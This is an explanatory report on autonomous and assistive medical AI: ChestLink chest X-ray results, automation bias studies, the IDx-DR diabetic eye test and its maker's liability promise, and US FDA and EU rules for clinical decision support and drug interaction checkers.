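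Three studies compared ChestLink's results with radiologists' readings. The Finnish figures in the table follow from the sensitivity (99.8%) and specificity (36.4%) in Oxipit's summary of that study. The Danish figures come from *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, and the British ones from AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

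| Setting | X-rays | Called normal by ChestLink | Missed findings among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish primary care | 9,579 | About 1,700 (18%) | About 10 |
| Four Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 10, one of them critical |
| British inpatients and outpatients | 82,761 | 9,821 (12%) | 426 disagreements with the clinical report, 15 of them clinically significant |

Oxipit has advertised automating up to 30% of the daily workload. None of the three settings came near that, and the Danish hospitals, where 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, were furthest from it.

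The Danish results also show that high sensitivity does not guarantee reliable normal reports. ChestLink identified 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), but 10 of the 130 X-rays it called normal were abnormal, so one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong. Most of those errors may have been minor, since the study counted any abnormality.

In the same study, radiologists' routine reports picked up 93.5% of the critical X-rays, against 99.8% for ChestLink. This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it also failed to classify 72% of the normal X-rays as normal. A radiologist that cautious would also rarely miss a critical X-ray, but would be of little use. Hospitals do want such caution, though, when the software is used only to remove a few very safe X-rays from radiologists' workload.

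A rule-out tool may also make different kinds of errors from a doctor. In a later study of another AI tool, Plesner found that the software's mistakes were on average potentially more serious for the patient than the radiologists', according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* He attributed this to radiologists taking the clinical situation into account. All three ChestLink studies ran the software alongside ordinary reports, so none followed patients whose X-rays the software had reported alone.

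### Who signs a normal report

No doctor signs ChestLink's autonomous reports. Sectra says normal studies are "reported and signed off automatically". If such a report misses a tumor, a court has no radiologist's reading to compare with the standard of care. The patient would have to make a claim against the hospital that chose to use the software, the doctor who relied on the report, or the software's maker.

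Hardian Health only assumed that Oxipit was ready to accept full liability. The European device regulation requires makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability but does not specify who must pay for a missed finding.

A CE mark may not make autonomous reporting lawful. Hardian Health reads European and British radiation rules as assigning the evaluation of an X-ray to a trained human practitioner, and in 2022 the standards of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists still called for a person to check AI output. *The diagnostic tests*, from NICE, the body that assesses medical technology for England's National Health Service (NHS), lists ChestLink among chest X-ray tools but describes only supervised use. In the NHS, the professional who reviews the X-ray makes the final reporting decision. A product certified for autonomous use can therefore function as a second opinion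 in the hospital.

### Rule-out use in the United States

As of late 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorized any software to report normal mammograms or chest X-rays without a radiologist. Constantin describes Vara's certificate as the first anywhere for closing a breast screening case. When Sectra (2026) announced in March that it was buying Oxipit, it said it would keep selling the products in Europe and seek the approvals needed for other markets.

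The FDA's four types of radiology software all leave the reading to a clinician. A typical example, qXR-Detect, highlights suspicious regions on adult chest X-rays. According to its clearance record on Innolitics, users must not treat its output as the primary interpretation.

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to wait before creating a route for autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations. They argued, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, that research had not yet shown how to make sure such software works equally well at different hospitals. The wide spread in the ChestLink results suggests their concern was reasonable, although the societies have an obvious interest in the matter.

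The European designs are also less applicable to American practice. Usually only one radiologist reads a mammogram in the United States, so MASAI's method has no second reading to eliminate.

US developers are working on draft reports instead. In June 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to two generative AI devices that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The radiologist's check would matter because such models can invent findings. At a February 2026 debate covered by RSNA, Dr. Hong described a comparison of four generative models for chest X-rays in which the rate of invented findings ranged from 5% to 55% across the models.

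### Do radiologists catch the software's mistakes?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

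When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. The setting was artificial, and nobody's care depended on the answers. But real products make far fewer mistakes than the study's 12 in 40, so radiologists in practice get less warning that the software can be wrong.

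In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) tested two remedies. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with sham AI results, 12 of which were wrong. On the X-rays that the sham AI wrongly labelled normal, radiologists missed the abnormality 2.7% of the time without AI and 33% with it. When the AI also drew a box around each area it flagged as suspicious, they missed 20.7%. Perhaps the lack of a box prompted the radiologists to look for themselves.

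The other remedy was to tell the radiologists that the AI results would not be kept. The false alarm rate on X-rays that the AI had wrongly flagged then fell from 86% to 80.5%, still far above the 51.4% without AI. Radiologists apparently defer more when a record will show that they disagreed with the software, perhaps because a jury might later see it. An audit trail requires that record, so keeping one may make radiologists more likely to defer. But the reduction in false alarms was small, and a hospital that deleted its AI results could not investigate its errors afterwards.

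A third remedy, tried on real patients, is PRAIM's safety net, which shows its warning only after the radiologist has committed to a reading. The software logged each step. It classed 3,959 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious, and showed a warning on the 2,233 that a radiologist had passed as unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that those cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second radiologist reading without AI might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, about half, so they were clearly not just obeying the software, but the study does not establish how many of the rejected warnings were right.

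The normal tag, by contrast, appears before the radiologist reads the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where they read with their usual software, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI had also classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. The cancer counts are small and the groups were not randomized, but automation bias would produce this pattern. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias to reduce unnecessary recalls, but the same bias could also lead radiologists to miss some cancers.

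Training is hospitals' first remedy for automation bias, but it does not seem to be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors randomly assigned to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The trial shows that trained doctors remained vulnerable to bad advice, but not whether the course helped, because it had no group of untrained doctors.

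Clinicians who use AI may also get worse at the task itself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers that had introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real and also happens in mammography, a trial like MASAI could miss it, because radiologists in its AI group had the software's help throughout. A hospital would notice only when the software was down, or when it compared its radiologists' unaided readings from before and after it introduced AI.

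## Diabetic eye screening: an autonomous test whose maker accepts liability

ChestLink's certificate left open who would be responsible for a chest X-ray report that no doctor had read. The maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test, has voluntarily accepted liability for its product. The FDA gave IDx-DR De Novo authorization in April 2018, the first for an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The Iowa company, then called IDx, is now Digital Diagnostics, and the product is now LumineticsCore.

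### Why patients miss the eye exam

Diabetic retinopathy occurs when high blood sugar damages the tiny blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye (Nicolaus, 2019). Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) noted that fewer than half of patients follow the recommended schedule, and that 15 years of large campaigns had not raised that share.

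Patients usually see a primary care doctor about their diabetes but need a separate appointment with someone else for the eye exam. Only about 0.02% of Americans are ophthalmologists or optometrists, according to Abràmoff, Tobey and Char's *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*. A primary care clinic can buy a retinal camera, but its doctors may not feel able to judge the photographs. Some clinics send the photographs to specialists elsewhere, with "varying success", according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

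### One patient's test

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes comes to her primary care clinic for a routine visit. She sees well and has never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Her doctor orders the test through the electronic health record. A medical assistant takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, which provides sharp central vision.

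The clinic's computer sends the four images to the company's server. An algorithm checks within seconds whether they show the right area and whether the focus, color and exposure are good enough. If not, the assistant tries again, and after repeated failures the software recommends drops to widen the pupils. In the company's trial, 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and 24% needed drops.

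Once the images pass, separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into a single result. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* gives the two possible results as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months".

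"More than mild" means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling of the macula, in at least one eye. A patient with mild retinopathy therefore gets a negative result. Specialists' guidelines recommend only a yearly check for such patients anyway.

### The trial behind the authorization

IDx enrolled 900 adults at 10 primary care sites and sought out some people with high blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of disease. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye ran the test after four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took a wider set of images through dilated pupils and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. This independent grading matters because Abràmoff, the lead researcher,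 founded the company.

Both the software and the reading center produced a result for 819 people:

| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. Correcting for the extra patients with high blood sugar changed these to 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets the company had discussed with the FDA, 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for sensitivity (81.8% to 91.2%) extends below its target.

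The software flagged everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. It did worse on swelling at the center of the macula, which can threaten sight and is hard to see in a flat photograph. It missed 3 of the 19 people whose thickness scans showed such swelling.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to the lower quality of photographs taken by newly trained staff. They also cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same standard. Those studies had different patients, but the software doesn't look worse than the exam it replaces.

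Another 33 people, 4% of the 852 whom the reading center could grade, got no result because the software rejected their photographs. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among those who got a result. A failed test is therefore no reassurance, and the label's instructions to clinics are to retest or refer these patients.

The accuracy figures exclude 73 people, including 40 whom the reading center could not grade. Of those excluded, 48% had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of those analyzed. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of those analyzed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance.

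### Limits on patients, cameras and users

The authorization covers people aged 22 or older with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms. The photographs must come from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Health care providers without experience in eye imaging may run the test after training, but only a physician can order it. According to the FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics may not use the test to diagnose diabetes or to look for any other eye disease.

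Using the system with a new camera requires new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study of LumineticsGo, a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye. The company ran the study at eight primary care practices in 2023.

The test checks for only one disease, but patients who have just had their eyes photographed may well believe they have had their eye exam. In the 2018 trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them were told to rescreen in 12 months. An eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cup during an ordinary exam. The label therefore advises separate glaucoma checks.

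### What clinicians still decide

The software determines only whether the photographs show more than mild retinopathy. The primary care doctor decides whether the patient is suitable for the test, explains the result, makes the referral and manages the diabetes. The eye specialist examines the patient, makes the full diagnosis and chooses any treatment.

A specialist can therefore correct a false alarm before it leads to treatment, but nobody checks a false negative. The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later tests offer more chances to find it. The agency also expected some of the missed patients to see an eye doctor that year, as guidelines recommend. This second reason is weak because many patients skip that visit, which is why clinics buy the product.

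Retesting is better protection, but mostly against disease that gets worse. In a separate study, 24 people took the whole test ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time. So if the software misses retinopathy in an eye, it will probably miss it again until the damage becomes more severe.

### Use and follow-up

The maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed the test, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Payment rules have helped adoption. Medicare set a national payment of $45 to $64 per exam from January 2022, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022). The exam also counts toward a quality measure that gives health plans a financial reason to get patients' retinas examined.

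Offering the test during a diabetes visit gets more people examined. In the randomized ACCESS trial, an autonomous AI raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The patients were already at the clinic, which makes the high rate less surprising.

The test can also help specialists by sending them fewer patients who don't need specialist care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports a trial that randomized groups of patients and found higher output at specialist clinics using the test.

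None of these figures measures how many people with a "refer" result see a specialist. The clinic's record system can book the appointment automatically, as Abràmoff explained in the American Medical Association article *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, but the patient still has to go. The quality measure counts documented retinal exams, so a clinic can meet it even if its referred patients never get treatment.

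### What the company has promised

Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Digital Diagnostics "assumes liability for the performance of the AI" and that the American Medical Association (AMA) now requires this. The AMA has no power to require it, but its *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) says developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability", through measures such as insurance and their agreements with users. The AMA reaffirmed the policy in 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026).

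The company's statement is only one sentence long. Abràmoff's fuller position appears in a review by Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues (2023), *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*. The maker should answer for harm when a clinic uses the device properly and within its label, and should carry malpractice insurance. The provider remains responsible for proper use and maintenance. On that division, the clinic would probably have to answer if:

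- staff tested someone outside the label, such as a patient with blurred vision or known retinopathy;
- the software gave no result and nobody retested or referred the patient;
- the result was "refer" and nobody told the patient;
- the doctor treated a negative result as proof that the eyes were healthy in every respect.

Liability would be harder to assign in some cases. If a dirty lens blurred part of a photograph and the quality check passed it anyway, the clinic would have failed to maintain the camera and the company's software would have failed to reject the image. Settling the dispute would require the original images and the model version. The company's server logs every transaction, according to the FDA's summary, so the company, which might have to pay, would hold much of the evidence.

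*Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* says that the system "carries medical malpractice and liability insurance". The company does not appear to have published the insurer's name, the policy limits or the contract terms it offers clinics. The contract terms matter because a company could accept liability in public and still limit the amount in its contracts. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, notes that makers may try to cap their total liability this way.

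It is also unclear what would count as a failure of performance. The label discloses that the software misses about one case in eight, so if it misses a patient's retinopathy, the company could argue that the product worked as described. The patient might still have to prove negligence or a defect.

The promise also doesn't stop a patient from suing the doctor. US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026). An agreement between the company and the clinic mainly affects who ultimately pays. Saenz and colleagues expect courts to favor doctors who followed a rigorously validated system, but say that only court decisions will bring real clarity. Nobody seems to have tested the company's promise in court, though the company may have settled claims privately.

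Few other makers seem to have followed. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". Competing autonomous eye tests include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. Neither test's maker is known for a similar public promise, though both may offer similar terms in private contracts.

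### Should the maker pay, and can it?

Abràmoff argues that doctors are rightly liable for their own medical decisions. But he told the AMA in an interview that a primary care doctor who uses the test is in effect outsourcing the eye exam decision to the AI, so its creator should be liable for how it performs. The doctor usually lacks the training to check the photographs, and holding her responsible for a misreading would not improve the next reading. The company can find the fault and correct it for every clinic. This reasoning seems right for errors in the software itself, but it doesn't extend to triage software, because a radiologist still reads the scan.

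The promise also helps sales. Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava say that settling the question of liability makes doctors more willing to accept the product. The promise is still just as valuable to a clinic, but the maker's commercial interest in it is a reason to read the contract.

A small firm's promise to accept liability is worth only as much as its assets and insurance. According to the AMA's article, four venture capital firms invested a combined $33 million, which is a large sum for a start-up but not for a company facing many claims of blindness. The company set its price at about $55 per patient. It started from the $175 that Medicare typically paid for an eye exam and the 30% of patients who had one. Spreading the same money across all patients gives $52.50 each. At $55, a single $1 million judgment would use up the revenue from about 18,000 tests, before any other costs.

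Insurance can absorb an occasional judgment of that size. A faulty software update is a greater risk because it could affect hundreds of clinics at once and produce many claims against one policy. If the claims exceeded the policy and the company failed, injured patients would seek compensation from the clinics, whose own insurers might not have expected to cover the software's errors. Some proposed laws would make insurance compulsory, but this would help only if the required limits were high enough to cover many claims at once. A clinic that wants to rely on the promise should ask for the policy limits, any cap in the contract and written confirmation that its own malpractice insurance covers the test.

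## Drug interaction checks: when software is a medical device

The diabetic eye test needed FDA authorization because it analyzes images and gives a result that no clinician checks. Most drug interaction checkers in US hospitals need no FDA clearance. Federal law does not count software as a medical device if it makes recommendations from ordinary medical information and lets a clinician see the basis for each one. In the European Union, the same kind of checker is a medical device and must carry a CE mark.

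### How a checker works

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin sees his doctor about a urinary infection. The doctor selects the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in the electronic health record. The checker looks up the antibiotic in a database of known risks, which a vendor usually compiles from drug labels and published studies. It then compares what it finds with the man's record:

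- Other drugs: the antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding.
- Allergies: sulfamethoxazole is a sulfonamide, so a recorded sulfa allergy would trigger an alert.
- Test results: trimethoprim can raise potassium, so a result that is already high may trigger an alert.

An alert usually shows the risk, a severity grade and a short explanation. The doctor can choose another antibiotic, keep this one and test the man's clotting more often, or override the alert. The check doesn't require AI, since the software only has to match entries in the record with entries in the database.

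The check can run when the doctor selects the drug or signs the order. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) CDS IG*, a technical guide from a health data standards organization, favors running it at selection where possible, because a warning should take less mental effort to use while the doctor is still deciding.

Checkers are subject to some regulation in the United States through a separate federal program that certifies health record systems. To be certified, a system must check for drug and allergy conflicts when a clinician enters an order. According to *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*, the program sets no technical standard for the check, which is expected to use only structured data, meaning coded entries. If a nurse typed the man's sulfa allergy into a free-text note, a certified system could miss it.

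### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the federal device statute. Under that section, decision support is non-device software, which the law excludes from the definition of a medical device, if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
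2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

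Software that analyzes scans, mammograms or retinal photographs fails the first criterion, even if its results are well explained. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on how it interprets the criteria, classifies a single potassium result in the health record as medical information but a stream of glucose sensor readings as a pattern. The third criterion covers nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors, but not patients, so an app that diabetic patients use to calculate their insulin dose is a device.

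Two of the FDA's examples concern digoxin, a heart drug that is toxic at high levels. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can fall outside the definition of a device. Software that uses a patient's symptoms and digoxin level to estimate the chance of poisoning, and indicates an antidote if the risk is high, is a device. Both programs read ordinary entries in the health record, but the second gives a specific treatment directive for an urgent decision.

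The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statute's test for the highest risk class. The health secretary can also bring a particular function back under device law, after notice and public comment, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published a new version of its guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing one from 2022, and made a minor correction on January 29. Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although AI appears in the text only in a list of methods a maker might describe. The law firm Covington concluded that the new version was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for most of the text, but two of the changes could let a lot of software onto the market without review.

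In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Developers found this hard to follow when only one option was clinically appropriate. The agency now says it will exercise enforcement discretion in that situation, provided the software meets the other criteria. This means it chooses not to apply requirements that may legally apply. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to judge for themselves when only one option qualifies.

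The other change concerns risk scores. The 2022 guidance stated that software giving a risk probability or score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA deleted this statement and added several risk scores to its examples of enforcement discretion. The two lawyers support lighter oversight of low-risk software but warn that unvalidated risk scores could endanger patients.

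The FDA hardly changed its position on time-critical decisions. Software for such decisions is still a device, but the FDA moved most of the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance still doesn't define how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical. In its examples, the FDA allows software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not software that predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements to prompt immediate action.

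The discussion of automation bias also moved to the fourth criterion, although Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) lists it as removed. The FDA argues that time pressure makes two kinds of error more likely: following wrong advice, and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency still supports this claim with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The criticism of the citation is fair. More recent experiments, such as those with radiologists reading mammograms, are good evidence that automation bias affects doctors, but they did not test the effect of time pressure.

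### What the clinician must be able to review

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians who the software is for, what data it needs, how the maker developed and tested it, and what is missing or uncertain about the particular patient. Makers may use another approach if it also allows independent review.

Two examples in the guidance show how this information can determine whether software is a device. In both, software ranks treatments by comparing the patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs supplies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and identifies those closest to the patient's case, so it is non-device software. The program for depression treatments is a device because it does not supply the full reports or identify the closest studies. A maker could apparently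 move the second program out of the FDA's jurisdiction by showing doctors more information, without changing the ranking.

Machine learning makes it harder for a doctor to check the basis for a recommendation. The guidance describes software that uses the written report of a mammogram and the patient's record to suggest follow-up. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software is a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most for her patient. With many neural networks, it would be hard to show which variables mattered most in a form that a busy doctor could check.

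In the 2026 version, the FDA asks for somewhat less detail than it did in the previous one. Makers can now summarize their general approach at a level that suits the user, and the FDA tells them to avoid information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or proprietary algorithms to welcome this. Doctors are probably more likely to read a short explanation, but it gives them less information for finding mistakes.

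### Four products

The FDA's guidance covers an interaction alert and three versions of a program that predicts heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The basic version uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

| Product | Criteria it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alert that shows its source | None | Not a device |
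| Cardiovascular risk from routine data | Third | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| The same risk for the next 24 hours | Third and probably fourth | Device under FDA oversight |
| The same risk using genetic data of unproven relevance | Third and probably second | Device under FDA oversight |

The interaction alert meets the criteria for non-device software because it uses coded facts from the record, warns a clinician about a possible problem and leaves the decision to her. The FDA gives such alerts as an example of non-device software, and adds that the software should prominently display an up-to-date source, for instance through a direct link to the current drug label. A checker that blocked the order outright would be less likely to meet the third criterion, which excludes software intended to replace the clinician's judgment.

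The basic cardiovascular program meets the first two criteria, since a BNP result is a single laboratory value. But it gives a specific output about one disease, so Gonzalez and Newberger read the guidance as treating it as a device that fails the third criterion but that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. The program must also meet the fourth criterion to go unregulated.

If the forecast covered the next 24 hours instead, the inputs and the screen could stay the same, but the doctor would have less time and might have to admit the patient before she could work out why the score is high. The guidance does not state which criteria this version fails, but the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions suggests that it fails the fourth. The agency has not said how it would treat a forecast for the next week or month.

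The genetic version is a device because it fails the second criterion, which requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of the information. Nobody has established that the variants matter for this prediction. If the program analyzed the patient's genetic sequence itself, it would also fail the first criterion, because the FDA counts a sequence as a pattern. Software that uses genetic data can still qualify for the exclusion. For example, the FDA accepts software that uses a patient's recorded BRCA1 status, a gene result linked to breast cancer, to suggest that the doctor consider more frequent mammograms.

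### Exclusion and enforcement discretion

The interaction alert and the basic cardiovascular program can both be sold without FDA review, but for different legal reasons. The alert is not a device, so the FDA cannot apply device requirements to it unless Congress changes the law or the health secretary issues the formal order described above. The cardiovascular program is a device, but the FDA has said in a guidance document that it does not intend to enforce the requirements. That document does not bind the agency or anyone else.

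Commentators sometimes confuse non-device status with enforcement discretion. Cooley writes that software with a single recommendation can now be non-device software, but the FDA says in its guidance only that it will exercise enforcement discretion. A company that relied on Cooley's wording might be surprised if a later commissioner withdrew the policy.

The FDA could have reinterpreted the statute instead of choosing enforcement discretion. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) argued that the agency's 2022 guidance had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the law. Enforcement discretion let the FDA avoid conceding this point and keep the option of regulating these products later.

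The FDA also made the changes without asking for public comment. Arnold & Porter suggests that the changes may be large enough to require public comment under the agency's own rules, in which case an opponent might challenge the guidance in court. The firm also says the FDA may have skipped this step because it did not consider the changes major.

In both categories, software is used in patients' care without the FDA having checked its accuracy before sale. A doctor might reasonably assume that a risk score in a hospital's record system had passed an outside test, when only its maker had tested it.

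### Snitem v Philips France

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach to prescribing software in a 2017 ruling. A 2014 French decree had required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips France, which sold such software for use in anesthesia and resuscitation, and the trade association Snitem challenged the decree. They wanted at least some prescribing software to count as a medical device, because a member state may not restrict the sale of a device that carries a CE mark.

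The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) that software is a medical device if it compares a patient's own data with the drugs the doctor is considering, to detect interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. This applies even if the software never acts on the human body. Software that only stores records, names the generic version of a drug or displays the contraindications in the manufacturer's leaflet is not a device. If a product combines several modules, only those with a medical purpose need the CE mark.

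The checker in the warfarin example would therefore be a device in Europe. The court's test is whether the maker intends the software for a medical purpose. A doctor's ability to review the reasoning, on which the US exclusion depends, does not remove the software from regulation. The case arose under a directive that the Medical Device Regulation has since replaced, but the regulation also defines devices by their intended medical purpose.

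### Rule 11 and its proposed revision

Under the EU's old directive, most stand-alone software fell into Class I, where makers certify their own products. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation moved most of it to Class IIa or above, which requires assessment by a notified body. According to Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, software is in Class IIb if decisions based on it may cause serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.

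An interaction checker is at least Class IIa. Read literally, the rule could put it in Class III, since a missed interaction can kill. EU guidance softens the rule by making the class also depend on the patient's condition and how much the information contributes to the decision. Bristows, a law firm, still criticizes the rule for stressing how bad an outcome could be and largely ignoring how likely it is.

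In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11 as part of a wider reform. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes some current requirements as disproportionate to the risks and acknowledges that a shortage of notified bodies created bottlenecks. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a Commission official said the change to Rule 11 was meant to align classes better with clinical risk and avoid moving software into higher classes.

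Lawyers disagree about whether the draft would do that. It would make Class I the default and refer to software "with a risk of causing" harm instead of harm that decisions "may cause". In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Bristows compared the old and new categories and concluded that no software covered by the rule would drop a class. If Bristows is right, an interaction checker would stay in Class IIa and the revision would largely miss its purpose. Much depends on how the Commission explains "risk", since even a remote chance of harm is a risk.

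In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, the trade association COCIR argues that several of the draft's terms are too open to interpretation and proposes adding oversight by a health care professional as a factor in classification. That would bring Europe closer to the fourth US criterion, although the software would remain a device. The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The revision does not yet appear to be law, so the current Rule 11 still applies.

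### How often clinicians override alerts

Doctors override most drug safety alerts. In their 2006 review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. Karen Nanji and colleagues found in a 2018 study of hospital inpatients that clinicians overrode about 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs.

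A high override rate does not in itself mean that clinicians are careless. If the man in the example had taken warfarin and this antibiotic together before, with extra blood tests, his doctor might sensibly do the same again. Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all the alert types they studied, but the share ranged from 98% for duplicate drugs to about 2% for warnings that a dose was unsuitable for a patient's kidney function. A hospital that looked only at its overall override rate would miss that difference.

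Inappropriate overrides seem dangerous. Adrian Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care, also in 2018, and judged 82% of them appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. By those rates, inappropriate overrides accounted for more than half of these injuries but less than a fifth of all overrides. The difference in rates is large, though sicker patients may have contributed to it.

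### AI that filters alerts or checks prescriptions

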